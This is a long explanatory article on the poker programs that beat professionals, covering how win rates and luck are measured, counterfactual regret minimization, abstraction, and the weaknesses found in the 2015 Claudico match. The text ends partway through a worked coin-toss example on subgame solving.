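# Poker programs that beat professionals: DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

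## Heads-up no-limit hold'em and how skill at it is measured

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus are computer programs that have beaten professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. DeepStack, built by a group at the University of Alberta with colleagues in Prague, beat a pool of 33 professionals online in November and December 2016. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Both played heads-up poker, in which two players face each other. Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon researchers with Facebook, won at six-player tables in 2019.

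### The rules and the size of the game

A hand of heads-up hold'em starts with two forced bets. The player in the dealer's seat posts the small blind, and the other player posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Then three public cards go face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each of these deals. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise it. A player who faces no bet can also check, which means declining to bet. If nobody has folded by the end of the river round, both players show their cards, and the player with the better five-card hand, made from their two private cards and the five public ones, wins the pot. The players swap seats after each hand because the seats are unequal, with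 the dealer acting first before the flop and second in every later round.

"No limit" means that a player may bet any whole number of chips, from a minimum up to all they have left. Researchers have adopted the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs, has used since 2010. Its blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, regardless of the previous hand's result. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that this reset makes each hand an independent sample of the same game.

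Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the decision points in this version exactly and found about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹. A decision point is everything a player can see on their turn: their own two cards, the public cards and all the betting so far. About 150 of the 161 orders of magnitude come from the possible sequences of bets. The cards account for the rest, since a player on the river can face about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards. With blinds of 1 and 2 chips and stacks of 400, which is still 200 big blinds, the count falls to about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ because there are fewer possible bet sizes.

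The larger figure exaggerates the difficulty somewhat because, as Johanson remarks, a program gains little from distinguishing a bet of 101 chips from a bet of 99. But even the smaller version is far too large to solve exactly. He estimates that the standard method would need more than 10²⁴ yottabytes of memory, and one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

### Why hidden cards change the problem

Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player's cards are hidden from the other, whereas in Go and chess both players see the whole position. Hidden cards make it possible to bluff, for example by betting a weak hand on the last round as if it were strong. Size alone does not set poker apart, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points and programs overtook the best human players at Go before any did so at no-limit hold'em.

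Take a pot of 100 chips on the river. The bettor holds either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and the opponent, with something in between, cannot tell which. The bettor bets 100. The opponent must now risk 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a share q of these bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

200q − 100(1 − q)

chips, which is zero when q is one third. Suppose that the bettor bluffs more than that, say with half of all bets. Then every call earns 50 chips on average, and the opponent should always call. If the bettor bluffs less than a third of the time, the opponent should always fold, and the strong hands collect nothing beyond the chips already in the pot. One bluff in three is the share that leaves the opponent no good answer. The opponent has a similar sum to do: a bluff risks 100 to win 100, so calling half the time makes bluffing worthless. With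 a bet of half the pot the right share of bluffs drops to one in four, and a no-limit player has thousands of sizes to choose from.

Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, gives two reasons why hidden information makes a game so much harder. The first is that the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, whereas a chess move is equally good however often a player makes it. The second is that the best play in one situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never arose.

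In the river example, the opponent has to weigh the bettor's *range*, the probability distribution over the private hands the bettor could hold. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands before the flop. If all hands are equally likely and the bettor would bet the size of the pot with 20 winning hands on the river, they can also bluff with 10 losing hands. But the number of winning and losing hands that reach the river depends on how the bettor would have played each possible hand on the earlier rounds, including those they were not dealt. A poker program therefore needs information about how the game reached its current point, whereas a chess program can search forward from the position on the board alone.

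### Equilibrium and exploitability

The one-third rule is part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. If a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper beats the rocks, ties with the papers and loses to the scissors, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. No other reply earns more. That 0.25 is the lopsided strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

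In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result from each seat. The opponent cannot gain by switching to another strategy, so the player cannot lose from the switch. If the minimum is v for the dealer's seat, it is −v for the other. A player who alternates between the two seats therefore averages at least (v − v)/2, which is zero, against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. An equilibrium player can still lose a match through bad cards, because the guarantee covers only the average result. The guarantee also fails with three or more players.

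An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, it only ties on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Poker is different because players can make outright mistakes, such as calling with a hand they should fold. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that even tying with an equilibrium strategy may be hard in a complex game, and that an opponent who chooses suboptimal actions will lose to it on average. A strategy that targets an opponent's habits can win more, but the opponent can then exploit that strategy. DeepStack and Libratus both aimed at a close approximation to equilibrium.

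A match score is therefore poor evidence of how close a program has come to that aim. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against always playing rock, although the first strategy can't be exploited and the second loses every round to paper. Moravčík and colleagues report the same thing in hold'em. Act1 and Slumbot, two leading programs from the annual competition, were statistically inseparable when they played each other, yet Slumbot proved considerably more exploitable in a test that searches for a strategy's weaknesses. A win over people shows that a program beats those people playing as they played. It doesn't show how much a perfect opponent could win from the program, which nobody can compute exactly for the full game.

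### Win rates and luck

Researchers state win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. Poker players more often use big blinds per 100 hands, and 10 mbb/game equals 1 big blind per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/game, which is a useful floor. Professionals regard 50 mbb/game, or $5 a hand with a $100 big blind, as a sizable margin.

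The problem is that $5 is small compared with the $20,000 a player can win or lose in a single hand. In 2015, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 90 mbb/game over 80,000 hands. Players consider that margin huge, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

DeepStack's published results allow a more exact estimate. Over 44,852 hands, its win rate in chips was 492 mbb/game, with a 95% interval of ± 220. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds on one hand, nearly 500 times the edge of 0.05 big blinds that a good professional hopes for. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, so narrowing it to ± 50, just enough to distinguish that edge from zero, would take (220/50)² ≈ 19 times as many hands, or about 870,000. One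 person would need about 4,800 hours to play them at 180 hands an hour, the pace professionals kept up at four tables in the Pluribus experiment.

### How AIVAT removes most of the luck

The Alberta group developed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", to adjust the result of each hand for luck. It needs the program's complete strategy and a value function, a rule that estimates how much the program will win on average from any situation.

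The first adjustment is for the luck of the cards. Suppose the program is estimated to be 2 big blinds ahead before the river card, averaging over every card that could come, and 10 ahead after the actual card is dealt. AIVAT treats the difference of 8 big blinds as luck and subtracts it from the program's result. If the estimate had instead fallen to −3, AIVAT would have added 5.

AIVAT then treats the program's own random choices in the same way. A program that must bluff some of the time is in effect rolling dice, and the dice can fall well or badly. Say that it bets with probability one third and checks with probability two thirds, and that the value function gives 3 big blinds for the bet and 0 for the check. The average before the choice is 1. If the program bets, AIVAT subtracts 2; if it checks, AIVAT adds 1. In general each correction is

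(average estimate before the event) − (estimate after the event),

and its own average is exactly zero, here ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1.

The last part uses the hidden cards. Because the opponent could not see the program's cards, the opponent would have acted the same way after the same public actions whatever the program held. AIVAT can therefore score the hand for every pair of cards in the program's range, weighted by its probability, instead of only the pair the program was dealt. It averages the corrections over the range in a similar way. The adjusted result is this weighted score plus the sum of the corrections.

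One remaining source of luck is the randomness in a human player's choices. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that people do not supply a probability distribution for their actions, so there is no average to compare a choice with.

Every correction averages zero, so AIVAT does not favour either side, even when the value function is bad, though poor estimates leave more noise. Players also cannot raise their expected score by playing to suit the method. Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands in which a weak program played itself, using a value function from a very crude model of the game. The standard deviation fell by 68%, enough to reach the same statistical confidence with a tenth of the hands. An earlier method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

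DeepStack's estimates were much better, and its adjusted win rate was 486 ± 40 mbb/game, compared with a raw rate of 492 ± 220. With the adjustment, an interval of ± 50 requires only about 29,000 hands, a thirtieth of the number needed without it, which a group of volunteers could feasibly play.

AIVAT relies heavily on its value function, and Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed how this can go wrong in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They took the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against five professionals at a time and tuned value functions after looking at the results. With one such function, every player at the table appeared to win by more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because players win chips only from each other. With others, they could "prove", at overwhelming levels of significance, that each player had won and that the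 same player had lost. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value function does not depend on the data, so researchers must choose it before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use that broke this rule, and they say that the Pluribus results were correct.

The warning matters most when the adjustment determines who won. Pluribus lost chips over those 10,000 hands, at a rate of 70 mbb/game with a standard error of 88, but the AIVAT-adjusted result was a gain of 48 mbb/game with a standard error of 25. The two figures are compatible because the raw result is too noisy to exclude a gain of that size, but only the adjusted figure supports the claim that Pluribus won this experiment. DeepStack's win is clear with or without the adjustment.

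### What "superhuman" should mean

The significance of a reliable win rate also depends on whom the program beat. In the strict sense, a program is *superhuman* if it has been shown to beat the best human specialists at the exact game in question. Beating other programs does not meet that standard, nor does beating professionals who mostly play another form of poker. Brown and Sandholm raise this objection to DeepStack, whose opponents were professionals but not specialists in heads-up no-limit. The DeepStack paper's title uses the term "expert-level". Libratus's four opponents were specialists in the game. Sandholm claimed "superhuman performance" for Pluribus in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, which says that each of the 13 professionals in the larger experiment had won more than $1 million at poker. Winnings on that scale indicate a strong professional, but not necessarily a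 specialist at six-player tables.

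## Counterfactual regret minimization and abstraction, the methods both groups used

DeepStack and Libratus built on the same methods for approximating an equilibrium in a game too large to solve exactly. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is an algorithm that improves a strategy through self-play, and abstraction shrinks the game enough for such an algorithm to handle. The Alberta and Carnegie Mellon groups had published most of these methods by 2013, and someone outside both groups added an important improvement in 2014.

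### Linear programs for small games

Before CFR, researchers usually computed equilibria by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be a player's probabilities for the three moves, and v the average result the player can guarantee. The player wants the largest v for which

p − s ≥ v,  s − r ≥ v,  r − p ≥ v.

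The left-hand sides are the average results against rock, paper and scissors. They add up to zero, so v cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when r, p and s are all one third.

The number of strategies in a game grows exponentially with the number of decision points. A player with 20 decision points and three actions at each has 3²⁰ complete plans, or about 3.5 billion. A formulation from 1992 avoids this growth by working with sequences of a player's own actions, so the linear program grows only in proportion to the number of game states. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon solved Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with one private card per player and about four million decision points.

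Even heads-up limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, was still too large to solve, with just under 10¹⁸ game states (a state includes both players' cards, so there are many more states than decision points). Researchers at Alberta simplified the game by hand in 2003, and Gilpin and Sandholm automated the simplification in 2006, but linear programs could handle only about 10⁷ states. By 2007 both groups had iterative methods that could handle 10¹⁰.

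### How CFR works

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues at Alberta introduced CFR in 2007, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, and used it on a simplified limit hold'em with 10¹² states. A player's *regret* for an action is the amount the player would have gained by always choosing that action instead of playing as they did. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. Each iteration goes as follows:

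1. Both players follow their current strategies. On the first iteration, these choose every action with equal probability.
2. At each decision point, the algorithm computes what each action would have earned on average if play had otherwise continued as before.
3. It subtracts the average earnings of the current strategy at that point from the value of each action, and adds the difference to the action's cumulative regret.
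4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to positive cumulative regret.
5. It adds the strategy it has just used to a running average, which becomes the final output.

The rule in the fourth step is *regret matching*, and it dates from work by David Blackwell in 1956. Write σₜ(a) for the probability of action a on iteration t, vₜ(a) for its value and Rₜ(a) for its cumulative regret. Then

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + vₜ(a) − Σ σₜ(b)vₜ(b)

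σₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rₜ(a), 0) / Σ max(Rₜ(b), 0),

where both sums run over all the actions b at that point. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them with equal probability.

For example, a player might have cumulative regrets of −10 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising. The positive regrets add up to 40, so the player folds with probability 0, calls with probability 30/40 = 0.75 and raises with probability 10/40 = 0.25. If the three actions are worth 0, 4 and −4 chips in the next iteration, the current strategy earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2 chips on average. Folding would have earned 2 chips less than that, calling 2 more and raising 6 less, so the cumulative regrets become −12, 32 and 4. The new probabilities are 0, 32/36 ≈ 0.89 and 4/36 ≈ 0.11, so the player still raises, but less often.

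These values are *counterfactual values*. They weight each situation by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to it if the player tried to reach it, ignoring the player's own probability of doing so. If that probability counted, a player who currently never raised before the flop would give zero weight to everything that follows a raise. The strategy for those situations would then stay the same, even if it was terrible, and the algorithm might never find that a raise followed by good play is profitable.

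This weighting also allows CFR to work on each decision point separately. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points. In the example with 20 decision points, the algorithm can therefore track 60 regrets instead of 3.5 billion.

The running average weights each iteration's strategy at a decision point by the player's own probability of reaching that point. If the player reaches it with probability 0.5 on one iteration and always bets there, then reaches it with probability 0.1 on the next and never bets, the average strategy bets there with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

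### What the average strategy guarantees

If neither player's average regret exceeds ε after T iterations, no fixed strategy would have earned either player more than ε above their actual average. In a zero-sum game, the two players' actual averages sum to zero, so the best replies to their average strategies can earn at most 2ε in total. A player who uses the average strategies and alternates seats therefore has an exploitability of at most ε.

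The remaining question is how fast regret falls. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret after T iterations is at most

D × N × √A / √T,

where D is the gap between the best and worst possible results, N is the number of the player's decision points and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. The bound on exploitability shrinks in the same way, so halving it takes four times as many iterations and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

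This general formula is very loose for poker. The largest game in the 2007 experiments had 57 million decision points, and even after two billion iterations, the formula would still allow an average regret more than a thousand times larger than D, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers proved a tighter bound for poker, and the algorithm did much better in practice. After 200 million iterations, the strategy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb/game within the simplified game. After two billion, which took four processors just under 14 days, its exploitability was 2.2 mbb/game.

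### Sampling the game tree

Plain CFR visits every state of the game on every iteration. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by drawing the cards at random, so each iteration visited only 18,496 of the game's 1.6 trillion states. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues extended the idea to other games and other kinds of sampling in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009). The work came mainly from Alberta, although Kevin Waugh was then at Carnegie Mellon. He later worked on DeepStack.

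In the variant called external sampling, the algorithm tries every action at each of one player's decision points. It draws the cards at random and picks the opponent's actions according to the opponent's current probabilities. It then passes the results back up the tree, updates the first player's regrets and swaps the roles. Situations come up in proportion to their probability, so the average update is the same as in plain CFR.

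Outcome sampling goes further and follows a single line of play, so it has to correct for the actions it leaves out. If it samples an action a quarter of the time and the action earns 8 chips, it counts the result as 32 when it samples the action and as zero otherwise, which again averages 8.

Sampling adds noise. At 95% confidence, the regret bound for external sampling is about 7.3 times the bound for plain CFR, so external sampling needs about 54 times as many iterations to guarantee the same bound. But each iteration is much faster. In a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, Lanctot and colleagues measured 28 seconds for an iteration of plain CFR and 99 microseconds for one of external sampling, about 280,000 times less.

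Noise matters more as the strategy gets close to equilibrium. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, writes that the sampled versions usually converge more slowly than full traversals, even after accounting for their faster iterations. But a program can use full traversals only if the game is small enough. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Libratus and Pluribus both used variations of Monte Carlo CFR to compute their *blueprint strategies*, which covered the whole game and were prepared in advance. The Carnegie Mellon team added a shortcut that usually skips actions with very negative regret, and Brown and Sandholm report that this made the computation for Libratus three times as fast.

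### CFR+

The next large gain in speed came from outside both groups. Oskari Tammelin, who had no university affiliation, presented CFR+ in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). This version of CFR needed less than a tenth of the iterations in his tests. He then worked with Alberta researchers to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em using CFR+, a result that Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*.

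CFR+ mainly differs from plain CFR by resetting any negative cumulative regret to zero. In the worked example, folding had a regret of −12. If folding then starts doing 3 chips better than the current strategy on every iteration, plain CFR needs five iterations to bring the regret above zero. CFR+ would have kept the regret at zero, so folding gets a positive probability after one iteration.

CFR+ also updates the two players in turn, visits the whole game without sampling, and gives later strategies more weight in the average because early ones are poor. The hundredth iteration counts a hundred times as much as the first. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) tested these changes on Rhode Island hold'em in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. Resetting the regrets helped on its own, and the heavier weighting helped further.

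They also proved that CFR+ converges, but only at the same guaranteed rate of 1/√T as plain CFR. The tenfold gain is an experimental result, partly explained by the faster response to change. It also depends on full traversals. Schmid writes that combining CFR+ with sampling usually does worse than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR. Sampling is therefore the better choice when a game is too large to traverse, and CFR+ when it is small enough to traverse fully.

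*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR+ does relatively poorly in games where some mistakes lead to very large losses. Suppose folding is worth 0 chips, calling 1 and going all-in −3,000. The first iteration gives all three actions equal probability and averages about −1,000 chips, so folding and calling both start with a regret of about 1,000. Calling is better by only 1 chip, so CFR+ takes about 1,400 more iterations to reduce the probability of folding to zero. Later variants, including Linear CFR, give less weight to such early regrets. DeepStack, which predates them, used a blend of CFR and CFR+.

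### Card abstraction

Even with faster algorithms, researchers had to simplify no-limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues describe the usual approach as reducing the game from more than 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴. This smaller game, called an *abstraction*, is made by merging similar hands and restricting bet sizes.

Some hands are exactly equivalent. Before the flop, the ace and king of hearts are worth the same as the ace and king of spades, and merging all such equivalent hands reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169 without loss. Gilpin and Sandholm developed an algorithm that finds these equivalences automatically. But a lossless abstraction of hold'em is still too large, so programs must also merge hands that are only similar.

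The simplest way to group hands is by *hand strength*, the probability of winning given the cards the player can see. This can treat two quite different hands as equal. One may have a 50% chance of winning whatever cards come, while the other needs a particular suit and will end up certain to win or certain to lose, with equal probability. The second hand is easier to play because the player will know before the last bets whether it wins.

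The 2007 Alberta program used the average square of the final hand strength, which separates hands with the same average strength. A hand that always ends at 0.5 scores 0.5² = 0.25, while a hand equally likely to end at 1 or 0 scores ½ × 1² + ½ × 0² = 0.5. The program sorted hands into ten equal groups, or *buckets*, on this measure, and split each bucket into ten on every later round. Programs with finer abstractions of this kind won more. The ten-bucket version beat a five-bucket version by 20 mbb/game in the full game. Later programs grouped hands with clustering algorithms such as k-means, and *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) describes this as the state of the art before 2017.

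All hands in a bucket share one strategy, even when their best strategies differ. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, which are very similar hands, though the difference between them can decide a large pot. The leading programs also discarded some information about earlier cards so that they could use finer buckets for the current round.

A more detailed abstraction usually helps, but Schmid notes that a strictly finer one can produce a strategy that is more exploitable in the full game. An equilibrium of the abstract game is safe only against opponents limited to that game, and real opponents can use distinctions that the abstraction omits.

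### Action abstraction and off-tree bets

The second part of abstraction restricts the betting. With 20,000 chips a player has almost 20,000 possible bets, but a program might consider only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and betting all its chips. The program can limit its own bets to these sizes, but its opponent can still bet other amounts. An opponent's bet of a size that isn't in the abstraction is called an *off-tree bet*, and programs usually rounded it to a size that was.

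Rounding a bet of 101 chips to 100 does little harm, but rounding a bet of 150 does more if the abstraction contains only 100 and 200. In the river example, the pot holds 100 chips and the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser. To make bluffing worthless, the opponent should call a bet of 100 half the time, 150 two fifths of the time and 200 a third of the time.

Suppose a human bets 150 against a program that rounds the bet down to 100. The program calls half the time, which is too often. The human stops bluffing and bets 150 only with winning hands, each of which earns on average the pot plus half of 150, or 175 chips. The same bet would earn 160 if the program responded correctly, and a bet of 200, the better of the two sizes in the abstraction, would earn 167.

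If the program rounds the bet of 150 up to 200, it calls only a third of the time. A bluff then earns ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 150 ≈ 17 chips on average, so the human should bluff with every losing hand. The program loses money whichever way it rounds, and a human who finds out which way that is can exploit it repeatedly.

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, showed at Alberta that rounding to the nearest size can leave a program very exploitable. They proposed choosing at random between nearby sizes, with probabilities that depend on how similar each is to the actual bet. At Carnegie Mellon, Ganzfried and Sandholm criticized the earlier rules as heuristics without theoretical justification and offered a replacement in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013). Their rule, the pseudo-harmonic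 mapping, treats a bet of x as the smaller size A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as the larger size B, measuring all three as multiples of the pot. For x = 1.5, A = 1 and B = 2, the probability is 0.4. The program then calls with probability 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4, which is exactly right.

The repair works in this example because the hand ends after the call. On an earlier round, a called bet of 150 would make a pot of 400 chips, but the program would continue with a strategy for a pot of 300 or 500, and the error would affect every later decision. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the abstraction. Even with the leading translation rule, the resulting strategy was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/game.

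An experiment in Schmid's thesis separates the effect of bet sizes from that of merged hands. It uses *local best response* (LBR), a test in which a simple program searches for profitable replies to a fixed strategy. The program's winnings give a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. The target strategy merged no hands but included only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. When LBR used only those actions on the last two rounds, it lost 536 mbb/game. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes on those rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/game against the same strategy, more than three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

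Adding more sizes to the abstraction would narrow the gaps, but Brown and Sandholm point out that this soon takes too much time and memory. Going from three bet sizes to six increases the number of possible sequences of four bets from 81 to 1,296, and the program needs a strategy for each.

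## Results and setbacks from 2008 to 2016

Programs beat professionals at limit hold'em eight years before they did so at no-limit. In between, researchers essentially solved the limit game. Carnegie Mellon's best no-limit program of 2015 lost to four specialists because of weaknesses that came largely from abstraction.

### Polaris and Cepheus at limit hold'em

The Alberta group's program Polaris first played professionals at heads-up limit hold'em in 2007. It won one match of 500 hands, tied one and lost two. An improved version played six professionals in 2008, winning three matches, losing two and tying one. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives both records. The 2008 result was the first win over professionals, but the record alone is weak evidence of superior skill. Five of the six matches had a winner, and a program as good as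 its opponents would win at least three out of five half the time.

Limit hold'em still looked hard to solve. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) pointed out in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* that researchers had solved checkers in 2007 but not limit hold'em, which has fewer states (9 × 10¹⁷ compared with 5 × 10²⁰). They estimated that the best existing algorithm would need hundreds of terabytes of memory to solve limit hold'em.

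In January 2015, Alberta researchers and Oskari Tammelin announced Cepheus, a program that used CFR+ to essentially solve limit hold'em. The game has about 10¹⁴ decision points, or 10¹³ after merging hands that are exactly equivalent. The solution is approximate because CFR+ approaches an equilibrium without quite reaching it, which leaves Cepheus very slightly exploitable. Its creators could compute how much a perfect opponent would win from it, so they didn't need a match against professionals to prove its strength. No-limit hold'em was far too large for this calculation.

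### The programs' own competition

Before 2015, researchers had mostly tested no-limit programs against each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Alberta entered the Hyperborean series of programs, and Carnegie Mellon entered the Tartanian series. Tartanian7 won the no-limit event in 2014, beating every other entry by a statistically significant margin, and Baby Tartanian8 won in 2016. Slumbot was another leading entry.

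All of these programs relied on abstraction, and the competition did little to expose its weaknesses. Ganzfried notes that the entries largely played fixed approximations of an equilibrium and did not look for each other's mistakes. A program could therefore win with large gaps in its strategy. Schmid reports that the local best response test won more than 3,700 mbb/game against both the 2014 Hyperborean and the 2016 Slumbot, about five times what a player loses by folding every hand.

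The Carnegie Mellon team had only such results to judge its program by when it challenged human specialists in 2015. Ganzfried, who built the program with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, writes that they "really had no idea what to expect".

### Claudico against four specialists

Claudico, an improved version of Tartanian7, played four professionals at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from April 24 to May 8, 2015. It was the first match between a program and professionals at no-limit hold'em. The four, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, all specialized in the heads-up game. Polk had published a ranking of heads-up players, with himself first, Kim second, Li third and, apparently, Les in the top ten.

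Each of the four players played 20,000 hands. The chips had no cash value, but the players shared a $100,000 prize fund. Everyone received at least $10,000, and the top three split the remaining $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer, so each player had a reason to win as much as possible.

To reduce luck, the organizers used duplicate scoring. They paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and put the partners in separate rooms. When one partner held a pair of aces against Claudico's kings, the other played the same deal with the kings against Claudico's aces. If the first partner won $5,000 with the aces and the second lost $10,000 with the kings, Claudico had outplayed the humans by $5,000 on that deal.

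Claudico's designers computed its blueprint by running CFR for several months on 961 processor cores of a supercomputer. They chose the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot up to all-in, and the program used the pseudo-harmonic mapping to interpret bets of other sizes. Claudico also rounded very small action probabilities down to zero. This rounding makes a strategy more predictable, but it had improved results in earlier experiments, and Ganzfried writes that nobody fully understood why.

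On the river, Claudico computed a new strategy during play instead of following the blueprint. It first calculated both players' ranges, assuming both had followed the blueprint so far. It then grouped hands by their chance of winning against the opponent's range and solved the resulting small game exactly with a linear program. The calculation used the actual pot size, so any earlier rounding errors in the pot size did not carry over.

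Some of Claudico's play looked strange to professionals. The name is Latin for "I limp", and limping means calling the big blind as the first player to act instead of raising or folding. Poker books treat it as a beginner's mistake. Claudico limped with nearly 10% of its hands and, according to the players' analysis, seems to have made money on them. Its bet sizes were also unusual. People mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes 20,000 chips into a pot of 500.

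The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/game. Ganzfried calls this "a relatively decisive win", but adds that it was significant at the 90% level and not at the 95% level that researchers usually require. Schmid describes the result as "still not statistically conclusive". A result between the 90% and 95% levels implies a standard error of roughly 47 to 56 mbb/game on a two-sided test, so the humans' real advantage could have been anything from about zero to about 200 mbb/game.

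Ganzfried also compares the margin with two challenge matches between specialists. Kim had beaten Nick Frame by 139 mbb/game and Polk had beaten Ben Sulsky by 247, so Claudico lost by less than Frame or Sulsky did. The comparison is weak because each match lasted only 15,000 hands. If the results were as noisy as DeepStack's, the 95% interval on each would be about ± 380 mbb/game.

The players' observations about the program are more informative than the score. Polk told Ganzfried that Claudico was strongest on the river. He seemed to regard its handling of off-tree bets, meaning bet sizes not included in its model of the game, as its biggest weakness.

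### The weaknesses players found

In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop, after putting close to half of its 20,000 chips in the pot. Its opponent had a pair of nines, which Claudico's hand would have beaten about a third of the time. A player with 10,000 chips already in the pot must add the other 10,000 to call an all-in bet, making a final pot of 40,000, so calling is profitable if the hand wins more than a quarter of the time.

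Claudico folded because it had rounded an earlier raise down and was using a strategy for a smaller pot, in which it had invested about 7,000 chips. Calling all-in in that smaller pot would have required another 13,000 chips and a 32.5% win rate to break even, so folding was reasonable. After the match, Polk reviewed the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that the fold made sense for the pot Claudico had assumed.

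A second mistake began with a raise on the flop that was slightly below the smallest raise in the abstraction. The mapping had only about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, but it did so in this hand. Claudico then folded on the turn after committing about three quarters of its chips, despite holding a strong pair and a chance of a flush.

Alberta's programs tried to limit such errors by making a bet they would not otherwise have made, to bring the pot back to a size included in the abstraction. Ganzfried objects that this replaces one bad action with another. Solving the rest of the hand using the actual pot size avoids both problems, but Claudico could do this only on the river.

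The third weakness was in the river calculation. On a board with three spades, Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a hand that contained no spade. Huge bluffs can be part of an equilibrium strategy, but some weak hands suit them better than others. A weak hand with the three of spades is better for bluffing than the three and two of clubs, because the opponent cannot have a flush containing that spade and is therefore slightly less likely to call.

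Claudico couldn't tell these two kinds of hand apart because it grouped hands by their chance of winning, and both had almost none. The team noticed the problem during the match and removed the largest bets from the river calculation. This may have been a mistake, because Kim said afterwards that, according to the players' analysis, the large bets had been making money for Claudico.

### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

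Ganzfried names extending the river calculation to earlier rounds as a promising next step, but Claudico's method had a theoretical flaw. A *subgame* in poker is everything that can follow a particular sequence of bets and public cards. Because players' cards are hidden, the right strategy for a subgame can depend on what the opponent would have earned in other parts of the game.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a coin toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. The first player can then sell the coin or play on. On average, selling earns $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the second player has to guess how the coin landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong.

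If the second player always guesses heads, the first player sells the coin when it lands heads, for $0.50, and plays on when it lands tails, for $1. That is an average of $0.75. If the second player always guesses tails, the first player earns $1 by playing on with heads and loses $0.50 by selling tails, an average of $0.25. The best the second player can do is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on with heads then earns

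0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.50,

exactly what selling earns. With tails, both options lose $0.50, so the first player averages zero. More generally, if the second player guesses heads with probability h, the best reply earns an average of |h − 0.25| dollars.

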